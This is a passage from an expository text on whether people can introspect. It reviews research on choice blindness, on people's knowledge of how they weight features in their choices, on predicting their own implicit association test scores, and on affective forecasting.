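In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 participants dragged a cursor to the more attractive of two faces. On some trials the program forced the cursor to the other face but then showed the participant's preferred face as the one chosen. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time, with high confidence, and were much less likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. They seem to have inferred their choice from where the cursor went, much as Bem thought people infer their attitudes from their behaviour. Some may have meant only that the computer had displayed the wrong result, but that wouldn't explain why they later chose differently.

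However, a missed swap doesn't always change a preference. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* analysed what people said when they didn't notice they had been given an investment they had not chosen. In 20% of the responses, they implied that their preferences had changed significantly. In 62%, they kept to their original preferences. These people still knew what they wanted from an investment but had overlooked that this one didn't offer it.

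### Noticing without saying so

People in the card trick may notice the swap but keep quiet because they doubt their memory, don't care much which face they hold, or don't want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. When the 2005 study came out, Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had confirmed the effect was real and that people had not just been afraid to speak. Later experiments have made his claim harder to accept.

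In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues combined the face task with an "elicitation interview", in which an interviewer helps someone revisit an experience and describe it in detail. Participants detected 80% of the swaps with the interview and 33% without it, according to Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. The interview may have recovered a memory of the choice or strengthened it by making people dwell on it, and it may also have made them readier to object. With some help, then, most people can tell a swapped face from the one they chose. This is better evidence that they can know which face they chose than that they can know why, because they can detect a swap without knowing the reason for their choice.

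Marchant and colleagues suspected that participants trust experimenters too much to question them. They gave 77 students the task on a computer, and one of the reasons students could select for a choice was "I chose the other card." After the first of three swaps, a fake Windows error stopped the program for most of them, and an actor playing the researcher came to fix it. He acted self-assured with some students and admitted to others that he wasn't really up to the job. Before the error, between 11% and 15% of each group had caught the swap. The next swap was caught by 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher and 11% of those who had met the competent one.

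The difference had shrunk by the last swap and was no longer statistically reliable, but two further experiments found a similar pattern. In one, the actor posed as another participant and gossiped about the laboratory in the waiting room. Five of the 20 students who heard that the laboratory was unreliable caught the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who heard that it was excellent. In the other, 442 people read different welcome messages online, and the effect was smaller. In both experiments, people who had reason to doubt the researchers also reported slightly more swaps that never happened. This suggests that they had become more willing to report a mismatch, not just better at seeing one.

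It doesn't follow that the others had noticed the swap and kept quiet. They may have had a vague doubt and dismissed it. How seriously someone should take such a doubt depends on how likely she thought a swap was beforehand:

$$\frac{P(\text{swap}\mid\text{doubt})}{P(\text{no swap}\mid\text{doubt})} = \frac{P(\text{swap})}{P(\text{no swap})} \times \frac{P(\text{doubt}\mid\text{swap})}{P(\text{doubt}\mid\text{no swap})}$$

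Suppose a participant feels doubtful 60% of the time when her card has been swapped and 5% of the time when it has not. Doubt is then 12 times as likely after a swap. If she thinks experimenters hand over the wrong card once in 1,000 times, her doubt raises the probability of a swap to only about 1%, and she will sensibly blame her memory. If she thinks they do it one time in five, the same doubt raises the probability to 75%. Vogel, Johansson and Hall (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, propose a model of this kind. The model also fits the behavior of the people in Buenos Aires who saw a wrong answer on their form and assumed they had put it there.

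### What the pupils show

Grassi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people notice the swap outright. They had 41 participants choose between colour photographs on a screen by guessing which had scored higher in a competition. In eight of 30 trials, the program then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before asking participants to explain their choice. Meanwhile, an eye tracker recorded their pupil size, since pupils widen when people are surprised.

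Participants reported 56% of the swaps during the task. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants marked the pairs they thought the program had swapped on a sheet showing all the pairs. They correctly marked 83% of the swaps they had not reported. All of them now said they had noticed the swaps, and 30 had already mentioned them before the explanation, when the experimenters asked whether anything about the experiment had been special. Ten people had reported no swaps during the task, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others had thought they had pressed the wrong key. One reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for the choice anyway.

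In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, as in most earlier studies. They reported swaps about as often as people in the first experiment, but later marked only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the unreported swaps. The results for photographs and faces differed greatly, however, and the test was also much harder with faces. People failed to mark nearly half of the swapped faces they had reported at the time.

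A rough correction is possible. Let $m$ be the share of unreported swaps that people marked, $r$ the share of reported swaps they marked, and $f$ the share of ordinary pairs they marked by mistake. If people remember the swaps they noticed in silence as well as the ones they reported, then

$$\text{share of unreported swaps that people noticed} = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
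|---|---|---|
| Unreported swaps marked later ($m$) | 83% | 29% |
| Reported swaps marked later ($r$) | 86% | 53% |
| Ordinary pairs marked by mistake ($f$) | 3% | 9% |
| Estimated share of unreported swaps noticed | 96% | 47% |

On this estimate, people noticed almost all the swapped photographs but missed about half of those they had not reported. The estimate could be too high, because someone who had noticed nothing might see a pair on the sheet, realize she would never have picked the photograph she had explained choosing, and infer it had been swapped. It could be too low if people keep quiet mainly about swaps that made little impression on them.

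The pupil data are harder to interpret. In both experiments, pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary trial, whether or not the person spoke up. For swaps that people neither reported nor marked later, the increase was statistically reliable with the faces but not with the photographs, where only 16 such trials were usable. Perhaps people noticed these swaps and then forgot them, or perhaps the pupil can respond to a mismatch the person is unaware of, as the drop in confidence in Argentina might also suggest. A wide pupil is evidence that the brain has registered something unexpected, but it doesn't show whether the person knows what it is.

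### The reply from Lund

The Lund group had also measured pupils, in a 2023 study by Philip Pärnamets and colleagues. Vogel writes that pupil size in that study hardly differed between undetected swaps and ordinary trials, but Grassi and colleagues write that pupils widened on undetected swaps too, though less than on detected ones. Vogel also scanned the brains of 57 people during the face task. When they detected a swap, activity rose in areas associated with monitoring rewards and with reasoning. When a swap went unreported, he found no area where activity rose. If people had been surprised but said nothing, some of the same areas should have responded, although a scan can easily miss a weak response.

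People may notice a swap but be reluctant to say so. To address this, Vogel warned half of the 200 participants in his online experiment that the program would sometimes show them the wrong face, and told them to catch it. They still missed 24% of the swaps, compared with 58% among participants who weren't warned. Politeness can't explain the misses in the warned group, and neither can the belief that swaps were part of the experiment, because finding them was the task. In 2005, the Lund researchers had been sure that most people would spot the swaps immediately if told to look for them. They were right about most people, but the remaining errors are hard to reconcile with the claim that people always know what they chose.

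People looking for swaps should miss no more of them than people who aren't, so the participants without the warning probably missed at least 24% of the swaps, or about two fifths of those they didn't report. They may have noticed the rest and kept quiet, or missed those too because they were paying less attention. The correction for the second experiment by Grassi and colleagues gives a similar figure. If their participants missed about half of the 68 swapped faces they didn't report, they missed about 20% of all the swaps. The two research groups disagree about what choice blindness is, but their data on faces are compatible with people missing roughly a fifth to a quarter of the swaps, and perhaps more when nobody has warned them.

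Some of Vogel's online participants may have been clicking carelessly. Neither experiment used a card trick. Someone who has watched her own card slide across the table has more reason to believe it is the one she chose, so she may overlook more swaps. She would also have to contradict the person sitting opposite her, so she may leave more of the swaps she notices unreported. Nobody knows how many of the swaps in the original 74% recorded as undetected were overlooked and how many were noticed but not reported.

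### Knowing what you chose and knowing why

Someone who really overlooks a swap doesn't know which face she chose a few seconds ago, but she presumably knew which one she preferred when she pointed to it. Similarly, Goethals and Reckman's students could state their current opinion on busing but not their earlier one. If she then praises earrings that only the woman she didn't choose is wearing, she is also confabulating, because she sincerely gives a false reason for her choice.

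Someone who notices the swap and plays along still knows what she chose. In the photograph experiment, ten participants noticed the swap but didn't mention it, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. They weren't confabulating, because they knew they hadn't chosen that picture. Their answers aren't evidence that they didn't know their real reasons, which nobody had asked them about.

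Others may change their minds. A man who was nearly indifferent between two faces may look at the one he did not choose, find that he likes it, and explain what he likes about it. His answer can correctly describe his present preference and be wrong only about his earlier choice.

Vogel thinks that people explain real choices the same way they explain swapped ones, by interpreting themselves, and that they have to work harder at it after a swap. He bases this on brain scans in which areas that people use to understand others were more active when they explained a swapped choice than when they explained a real one. No area was more active for the real ones. But the scans only measured the difference between the two kinds of explanation, so they can't establish that an ordinary explanation is also an interpretation. The extra activity might also come from puzzling over a face that didn't look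 quite right.

The swaps show that fluency and detail are poor evidence that a stated reason is true, since people can give fluent, detailed reasons for choices they never made, whether or not they know they are doing it. This doesn't mean people are usually wrong about why they made their real choices. To find out whether a man really chose a woman's face for her eyes, a researcher would need many of his choices among faces whose eyes differ.

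## Can people say how much each feature counted in their choices?

Psychologists have collected long series of choices like this, though usually between homes, jobs or films described by a list of features. They vary the features independently, so that the bigger home sometimes has the worse kitchen. If a woman keeps choosing the bigger home even then, size evidently matters more to her than the kitchen. Researchers can estimate how much more from her choices, then ask her and compare her answer with the estimate.

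### Working out the weights

The standard method starts from the same weighted sum as the jacket example. Suppose that a woman judges homes by size, kitchen and quietness, each scored from 0 for the worst on offer to 1 for the best:

$$V = w_1 \times \text{size} + w_2 \times \text{kitchen} + w_3 \times \text{quiet}$$

People don't always take the option with the higher value, because they hesitate, misread and change their minds. The logistic choice rule allows for this by turning the difference in value between homes A and B into a probability of choosing A:

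$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(V_A-V_B)}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures her consistency. If it is zero, she is equally likely to choose either home. The larger it is, the more reliably she chooses the home she values more.

| | Home A | Home B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Suppose she chooses home A. If her weights are 0.6 for size, 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.4 for quiet, A is worth 0.12 more to her than B. With $\beta = 5$, she had a 65% chance of choosing it. If her weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, A is worth 0.34 less to her than B, and she had only a 15% chance of choosing it. Her choice is about four times as likely under the first set of weights.

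A single choice is weak evidence, but the odds from separate choices multiply. Ten choices that each favoured the first set of weights by 2 to 1 would together favour it by about 1,000 to 1. Researchers use a computer to search for the weights that make the whole series of choices most probable.

Suppose the fitted weights for size, kitchen and quiet are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, and the woman reports 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. She is right that size mattered most but wrong that the kitchen mattered more than quiet. Her reported and fitted weights correlate .5 and differ by 0.13 on average. These two measures can disagree. If she had reported 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation would be 1, even though each number is half the fitted weight.

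Weights also depend on which homes are on offer. Someone who cares about space will give size a large weight if the homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, but very little if they range from 1,900 to 2,100. "Size mattered most" can therefore be true for one set of homes and false for another, even if the person's taste stays the same.

### Experts who knew the textbook

Many of the early studies tested experts. Clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from their scores on a long personality questionnaire, and stockbrokers assessed shares using indicators such as growth potential. The experts then stated how heavily they had relied on each piece of information, and researchers compared their answers with weights estimated from their judgments by regression. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and concluded that self-insight was poor. Every study that allowed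 the comparison had found "serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights".

Nisbett and Wilson thought this verdict was fair, but they were struck that almost all the studies had found at least some agreement. Apart from the experiments on murmured approval, this agreement was almost the only evidence they could find that people can report what influenced them. They explained the agreement by the experts' training. A clinician learns that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, so he could state his weights before seeing a single patient. Nobody would call that "prospective introspection", they wrote, since he is only remembering what he was taught.

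Nisbett and Wilson proposed that researchers could check this by asking a stockbroker for his weights before he sees the shares, what weights he was taught, or how a colleague weighs things. If those answers predicted his judgements as well as his own later report did, the report would be no evidence of awareness. They expected such checks to show little or no awareness, but had no data from any. Their explanation also fits clinicians better than people choosing a flat or a film, since nobody is taught standard weights for those choices.

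A mismatch between stated and fitted weights may also arise because the fitted weights are wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such a study compares a judge's description of a judgement with a statistician's, and that either could be wrong. His example is a formula that estimated applicants' chances of a university place from seven pieces of information. When he analysed the formula's output with the regression used for human judges, only five of the seven appeared to matter. A person who had followed the formula exactly, and reported using all seven, would have seemed to overstate how much information she used.

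Rakow also asked mental health practitioners to pick the description that best matched how they assessed patients. Many chose descriptions in which one piece of information determines whether to look at the next, or in which a strength in one respect can't make up for a weakness in another. No fixed set of weights describes such a method, so these practitioners have to misdescribe how they assess patients if a researcher requires them to give weights.

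Even people who know their weights may find it hard to put numbers on them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested recognition instead, and found that people could pick out their own weights when they saw them. This is a more sensitive test, just as recognising a face is easier than drawing it. But it doesn't show where the knowledge comes from, because people might recognise their weights by remembering their past choices. Someone who remembers always choosing the highest salary can rule out any set of weights in which salary counts for little.

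### Fourteen choices and a report from the day before

Older studies often required more than 100 judgements from each person. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, worried that so many would tire people and push them towards simpler strategies than they would normally use. They borrowed a technique from market research, conjoint analysis, that needs only about a dozen choices. It estimates how appealing a person finds each level of each feature, such as a 15-minute or a 45-minute commute. The weight of feature $j$ is its share of the total distance between best and worst levels:

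$$\text{weight}_j = 100 \times \frac{\max U_j - \min U_j}{\sum_i (\max U_i - \min U_i)}$$

If the best size adds 3 points of appeal over the worst, the best commute adds 2, the best school district adds 1 and nothing else matters, then size has a weight of 50%, commute 33% and school district 17%. Unlike a simple weighted sum, the method can handle a buyer who likes mid-sized houses best. Because each person makes so few choices, the method partly fills the gaps in their data with what is typical of the whole sample.

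In one study, 825 people each made 14 choices among three homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners described by six features. Then they divided 100 percentage points among the features according to how much each had counted. For each feature, Cash and Oppenheimer correlated these stated weights across people with the weights fitted to their choices. The correlations averaged about .5 in all four areas.

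That score is low partly because 14 choices can't pin down anyone's weights exactly. Cash and Oppenheimer worked out what each participant would have chosen by following their stated weights exactly, then ran those simulated choices through the same analysis. Even these scored only .59 to .65. Real and simulated participants differed more clearly on another measure. Stated and fitted weights predicted different choices 14% to 17% of the time for real participants, and 6% to 7% of the time for simulated ones.

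The correlations also address part of Nisbett and Wilson's objection. They compare people with one another, so a belief that everybody shares, such as that buyers care about price, can't raise them. People who reported giving school districts more weight also tended to give them more weight in their choices.

Another 239 people chose between homes twice, a day or two apart, and stated their weights after each set of choices. This is close to asking people for their weights before they choose. The weights they stated the second time predicted 83% of the second set of choices, and the weights they stated the first time predicted 82%. Guessing would get a third right. Having just made the choices improved the predictions very little, so people may mostly have been reporting what they generally care about in a home. They could have first learned that by introspection, but they didn't need to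 observe themselves making these particular choices to report it.

The weights people said they gave each feature predicted about 82% of their choices on the second day, almost as many as the 84% predicted by weights fitted to their first-day choices.

Cash and Oppenheimer also tested whether people who know their weights make better choices. They had 220 people choose between three real pop songs based on descriptions of features such as tempo and length, then listen to all three. About 40% most enjoyed the song they had chosen, compared with the third or so expected by chance. People who knew their weights better were not reliably more likely to choose their favourite, but when they chose a different song, they tended to lose slightly less enjoyment. A listener can know that she chooses songs for their tempo even if tempo isn't what makes her enjoy them.

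### A hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether people know how much each feature counted in their choices. They recruited people in the United States for five studies and excluded about a quarter of them, for reasons such as failing comprehension checks or giving contradictory answers, which left 1,144 participants.

In the first three studies, each person made 100 choices between two options, with nine features of each shown in a table. Two studies used imaginary homes to rent, and the third used real films, with ratings for features such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. People choosing films knew they would have to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. Everyone had to wait seven seconds before answering, which discouraged rushing.

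Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and named the one that had mattered most. They also reported whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

- choosing by a single feature and ignoring the rest
- giving every feature they considered the same weight
- noting only which option was better on a feature, and not by how much

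These combine into five simplified methods, since someone who uses only one feature can't also weigh several equally. The full weighted sum is a sixth method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody used the full sum, but it best described only 40% of these people. Applying it to the others could have made them seem wrong about themselves, which is Rakow's complaint.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
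|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Average correlation for observers | .63 | not tested | .32 |
| People who named their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Morris and colleagues calculated each correlation within one person, across the nine features, so their correlations are hard to compare with Cash and Oppenheimer's. If nearly everyone cares more about rent than about the garden, a person can score well by reporting the common order of importance, without knowing how she differs from other people. The figures of .80 and .5 may therefore reflect similar amounts of self-knowledge.

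People knew much less about their method than about their weights. They named the right method two to three times as often as the one time in six expected from guessing, but most still named the wrong one. Some of those errors came from the analysis. When the researchers simulated people who used known methods, their procedure identified the right shortcuts in 80% to 90% of cases or more.

People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. People who described themselves on questionnaires as reflective or insightful were no more accurate than others. Cash and Oppenheimer's participants rated their confidence in their stated weights at about 80 out of 100 in every area the study covered.

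The researchers also described the task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results for homes. Their average guess for the correlation was .44. Only three guessed .80, and nobody guessed higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of .32. The decision scientists also guessed, on average, that 36% of people would name their method correctly, which was almost exactly right. Their field had absorbed the 1977 paper, and they greatly underestimated how well people knew which features mattered to them, but not how well people knew the way they combined those features.

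### The people who watched

Accurate reports might come from common knowledge or from remembering one's own choices, so Morris and colleagues added observers in their last two studies. Nisbett and Bellows's observers had only a bare description of each factor. In the Morris studies, each observer followed one person's choices from start to finish, pressing the same button that person had pressed, and then answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. The observers earned more money for more accurate answers, while the choosers earned nothing extra.

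The observers did quite well with the homes, because they could see a pattern such as always renting the bigger one without any introspection. But the people who had made the choices did better. Their reported weights accounted for twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. They were also more likely to name the right method, though the difference was only just statistically reliable. Newell and Shanks had already cited three studies from the 1980s in which people outdid observers, but this comparison is stricter because the observers saw everything the person had done.

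The choosers may have been more accurate than the observers because they already knew ordinary facts about themselves. A woman who has always hated noise can report that quiet mattered to her without having noticed how she made any of the 100 choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and similar respects. Neither result is strong evidence against the explanation. You can know that you hate noise without ever having rented a home, and two women of the same age and background may feel differently about it.

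They could also have remembered what they looked at. Someone who read only the rows for rent and size knows that the other seven didn't count, but an observer who sees the whole table doesn't know that. Or they may have decided after a few pairs to take whichever home was larger, and remembered the decision. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people could remember such things, but they counted this as access to the contents of the mind and not to its processes.

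On that reading, the results for weights are compatible with most of what Nisbett and Wilson wrote. But the results conflict with their prediction that people's reports would generally be no more accurate than observers' guesses, and with their suggestion that superior self-knowledge is rare. Knowledge of method is closer to what Nisbett and Wilson meant by a process, and people's advantage over observers there was small.

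### Favourable conditions

Morris and colleagues told people at the outset to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Few people pay such attention when they shop, and the participants in the 1977 studies were not told to do so. The results therefore show what people can report when they are paying attention, which could be much more than they can report about an ordinary purchase.

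About half of the people choosing homes also made the task easier by using a single feature, since they could get a correlation of nearly 1 just by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly, as the table shows. The averages also held up when the researchers ignored features that people said they hadn't used, so the accuracy didn't come only from people knowing what they had disregarded. But the number of people who used one feature suggests that making 100 choices in a row led people to adopt simple rules, as Cash and Oppenheimer feared. A rule adopted on purpose is easier to report than a mixture of impressions. In the film study, only 15% of people relied on one feature, and accuracy was clearly lower.

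Every feature in the table was a sensible reason for choosing a home or a film, and the researchers asked about each one by name. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate under these conditions, because the real causes were plausible and easy to notice. Only people's advantage over observers counts against their theory. Someone viewing a real flat may also respond to the light or the smell of the stairwell, and nobody asks her about each of these afterwards. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that features may be harder to report when they are less explicit, and that people may weigh features differently in real life than they do with tables.

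### Right about rent, wrong about position

They did not test influences that people would find implausible. They placed each home on the left or right at random, which kept position from distorting the weights, but they did not estimate the effect of position or ask anyone about it. They also excluded people who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. This is a reasonable way to remove careless participants but would also remove anyone with a very strong position bias.

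The gap matters because people can know all nine weights and still overlook a tenth influence. Suppose that being on the right adds a small amount $b$ to an option's value:

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9 + b \times \text{right}$$

Let $b$ be 0.1 and $\beta$ be 5, as before. If one home's features make it worth 0.5 more than the other, she chooses it 95% of the time when it is on the right and 88% of the time when it is on the left. Position hardly matters here, so she could report her nine weights perfectly, deny that position had any effect, and be nearly right.

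If she instead chooses between two identical pairs of stockings, every feature is the same for both, so the nine terms cancel and only $b$ remains. She takes the right-hand pair 62% of the time. The small bias that was barely noticeable in her choices among homes is now the only thing favouring either pair, so knowing accurately what she looks for in stockings doesn't help her explain her choice. The 1977 experiment removed every influence that people know about, whereas Morris and colleagues left out the ones people are probably unaware of. Most real choices lie between the two, and hidden influences matter more as the options get closer in value.

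The study of the Belgian teacher points to another kind of error that weights can't reveal. In the tables of homes, the researchers gave the value of each feature, but the students had to judge for themselves how appealing the teacher's accent was, and his manner changed their judgment. A student could know exactly how much weight she gives to a teacher's accent without knowing why this one grated on her. Likewise, a buyer may be right that the kitchen decided her choice, but unaware that it looked better to her because she liked the estate agent.

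Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh features. To connect the two lines of research, Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people can accurately report such a change. If they can, they could hardly have got the answer from common sense or from knowing their own tastes. Failure would mean that people make the kind of errors Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 even in a task where they are otherwise accurate.

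### Learning to notice

Perhaps people miss some influences only because they aren't looking. Adam Morris, who led the study of homes and films, develops this idea in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*. The title refers to an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, in which people who were busy with another task failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. People who aren't preoccupied see the gorilla easily. Morris suggests that people similarly fail to report many steps in their decisions because their attention is on the options, and that they could become aware of these steps by directing their attention inward.

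Timothy Wilson has taken the opposite view. In *Strangers to Ourselves*, he wrote that people have no direct access to these processes "no matter how hard we try", because the processes are part of how the brain is built. If Wilson is right, practising introspection can only make people's guesses more elaborate.

Morris thinks attention would reveal only part of how people make judgments. When people estimate how common murder is, they often try to think of examples and judge by how easily these come to mind. He thinks a person could learn to notice herself searching for examples and finding it easy. She could not observe how her memory retrieved them, any more than George Miller's readers could observe how they came up with their mothers' maiden names. Similarly, a trained shopper might notice that she was comparing each pair of stockings with the last, but not why one pair caught her eye.

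Morris acknowledges that the existing evidence is circumstantial. Much of it comes from therapy. Aaron Beck, who founded cognitive therapy, reported that his patients had thoughts of which they were "only dimly aware" until he directed their attention to them. Cognitive behavioural therapists still teach people to notice such thoughts, for instance by writing them down. The treatment helps many patients, but it could help them without improving their introspection. A patient whose therapist has told him to look for harsh thoughts about himself will probably report some, whether he has noticed them or inferred that they must be there.

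Researchers could test the training against people's choices instead of relying on their word. They could train a randomly chosen half of a group to attend to their own decisions, give everyone the same series of choices, and see whether the trained half's reports came closer to the weights fitted to their choices. Morris and colleagues could not make this comparison in their data because they had told everyone to pay attention. In MacCoun's small experiment, telling students to attend carefully made no detectable difference, but a single instruction is much less training than weeks of practice.

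Even if people learned to report their weights more accurately, that wouldn't show that they can learn to detect influences they normally deny. To test this, researchers would need to plant an influence, such as position, for some of the trained people but not others, and ask all of them about it. The second group is needed because training that warns people about hidden influences may simply make them more willing to report one. In the experiments with the incompetent researcher, suspicious participants reported more swaps that had happened, but also slightly more that hadn't. If 40% of trained shoppers said that position had swayed them when it had, and 38% said so when it hadn't, the training would have made them doubt themselves without teaching them to detect the influence.

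## Do people know what they like, and what they will like?

A shopper who can't explain why she chose the green jacket may still be right that she likes it. Nisbett and Wilson largely conceded that people have this kind of knowledge and did little to test it. Testing it requires some sign of liking besides what the person says at the time. Psychologists have used people's reaction times, their happiness after events they had tried to imagine, and their feelings about real romantic partners.

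### Guessing one's own test results

The Implicit Association Test, or IAT, infers liking from speed. In one version, a person uses two keys to sort pictures of Black and White people and words with good and bad meanings. For part of the test, White faces share a key with good words, and for another part they share one with bad words. If she is faster in the first part, the test counts this as a preference for White people. Leaving out some details, the score is

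$$D = \frac{\text{average time with White and bad together} - \text{average time with White and good together}}{\text{standard deviation of her times}}$$

If she averages 800 milliseconds in the slower part and 700 in the faster one, with a standard deviation of 250, she scores 0.4.

Scores on the Implicit Association Test agree only weakly with what people say about themselves, with an average correlation of .24 in one meta-analysis. Many psychologists concluded that the test measures attitudes people don't know they have. But people's answers can also differ from their scores when they are aware of their reactions. A woman may notice that she reacts less warmly to a Black face, reject that reaction because she believes in equality, and give her considered opinion when someone asks.

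In 2014, Adam Hahn and his colleagues tested this by asking people to predict their own scores. Participants first rated how warmly they felt towards various groups, from 0 to 100. They then looked at the pictures they would have to sort and predicted their results on five tests, which compared Black people, Latinos, Asians, children and celebrities with ordinary White adults. Finally, they took the tests. Gödderz's doctoral dissertation, *Tell Me Your Biases* (2023), gives the average correlation between a person's five predictions and five scores as .54. The same participants' warmth ratings correlated only .21 with their scores.

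Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 studies that used this procedure, counting Hahn's original experiments as one study. In all 17, people predicted the pattern of their scores better than chance. They were more accurate in the laboratory (.47) than online (.27). Hahn ran or closely supervised every study, so replications by other groups would be valuable, but the researchers fixed their selection rules and analyses in advance.

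An earlier version of the meta-analysis in Gödderz's dissertation, covering 1,734 people, compares three ways of predicting a participant's scores.

| What predicts a person's pattern of scores | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Her own predictions | .44 |
| Another participant's predictions | .33 |
| Her own warmth ratings | .23 |

For the middle row, the researchers paired each participant with a random stranger from the same study, and repeated the pairing 1,000 times. The strangers had been predicting their own results, but their predictions were still three quarters as accurate for the participants' results as the participants' own predictions, because people tend to react to these groups in similar ways. The participants' own predictions were more accurate than the strangers' in 16 of the 17 studies. They also matched the results much better than the participants' warmth ratings did,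 so participants weren't simply repeating the opinions they had already given.

These correlations measure how well people know which groups they react to more favourably, but not how well they know the strength of their reactions. Suppose Ann scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three tests and Beth scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and both predict 1, 2 and 3 on the rating scale. Each has predicted her own pattern perfectly, but their predictions don't show that Beth's reactions are stronger. When Gödderz compared people with one another on each test, the correlation between predictions and scores averaged only .22. In one of Hahn's studies, participants believed on average that they were less biased than the other participants, which can't be true of a whole group.

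Some of this error comes from how people label their reactions. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, had 105 people at the University of Cologne predict their results on tests comparing plain bread with rolls, croissants, crispbread, cake and sweet pastries. Participants predicted their own pattern of results about as accurately as people had with social groups, but their predictions better distinguished those with stronger preferences from those with weaker ones. People tended to describe a bias about a social group as mild when they would have called an equally strong preference for a pastry moderate or strong. They may be reluctant to admit to a strong bias, or they may not know what counts as strong because people compare their prejudices with one another less often than their tastes in food.

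### Insight or a good guess?

Accurate predictions about baked goods are also harder to attribute to common knowledge, because tastes in bread vary more than reactions to these social groups. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) found much the same with tests of gender stereotypes. People's own predictions were more accurate than random strangers' predictions or a prediction based on the typical pattern.

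But people could also predict their results from their own stated opinions. The participants in Cologne had just rated how much they liked each food, and someone who says she loves croissants can expect the test to show that she likes them, without noticing any quick reaction to them. For social groups, she could start from her stated opinion and adjust it for what she knows about prejudice in her society. The adjustment would make her predictions better than her warmth ratings alone, and knowing her own opinion would make them better than a stranger's. So neither comparison in the table rules out this kind of inference.

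To rule it out, researchers would need to separate people's quick reactions from their stated opinions. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026), in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, did this in eight experiments with 6,794 participants. They introduced unfamiliar targets and shifted participants' stated opinions of them in one direction and their test scores in the other. Participants then predicted their scores with little or no accuracy, and often got the direction of the change wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, reports a coefficient of .35 between predictions and scores for people whose opinions and scores agreed, but only .06 for people whose opinions and scores conflicted.

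*The Explicit Anchor* (2026) reports similar results from three experiments in which 3,182 people learned to like or dislike nonsense words. When participants' stated opinions conflicted with their test scores, their predictions were less accurate than chance. Guessing would have produced chance accuracy, so they must have been following a misleading cue, probably their stated opinions.

This is the best evidence so far that people infer their test results, but it comes from attitudes that were only minutes old. A reaction to a nonsense word may be too faint to notice, unlike a lifelong reaction to dogs or croissants. A small study found evidence against inference. In *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) showed some people an unfamiliar image 30 times, too briefly for them to see it consciously, and didn't show it to others.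 Only those exposed to it predicted their test results accurately. But the exposure may also have made them consciously like the image, as the people in W. R. Wilson's experiment liked tones they didn't remember hearing. They could then have predicted their results from that liking.

Philosophers disagree about what successful prediction proves. Jules Holroyd maintains that people learn about their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that participants in Hahn's study predicted their results before taking the tests, so they couldn't have observed how they did. But people can predict what they will do from what they have done before. A man who has often felt himself tense up around a group of strangers can guess his result before he takes the test.

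People may also fail to notice reactions they could notice if they tried. Gödderz investigated why people are often surprised by their IAT results even though they can predict them. She concluded that people often don't notice the reactions until they pay attention to them. Adam Morris suggests something similar about the steps in a decision. He has found that people are quite accurate about which features of a home they care about, but in the experiments with unfamiliar targets, which he also worked on, people were poor at predicting reactions that conflicted with their opinions.

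A fast reaction isn't a person's real preference, so her stated preference needn't be judged against it. If a woman says she prefers crispbread to croissants and a test of her fast reactions suggests the opposite, she may be wrong about how quickly she associates croissants with good things but still right that, all things considered, she would rather have crispbread.

### Imagining how it will feel

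The shopper's prediction that she will enjoy her jacket all winter is a different kind of claim, an affective forecast, which she can check by waiting. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* summarizes research in which people often correctly predict whether an event will make them feel good or bad, and even which emotions they will feel. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be at first and how long it will last. They usually overestimate both, an error known as the impact bias. Researchers have reported it for vacations, major purchases, family visits and dental appointments, and *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* adds Valentine's Day, breakups and soccer matches.

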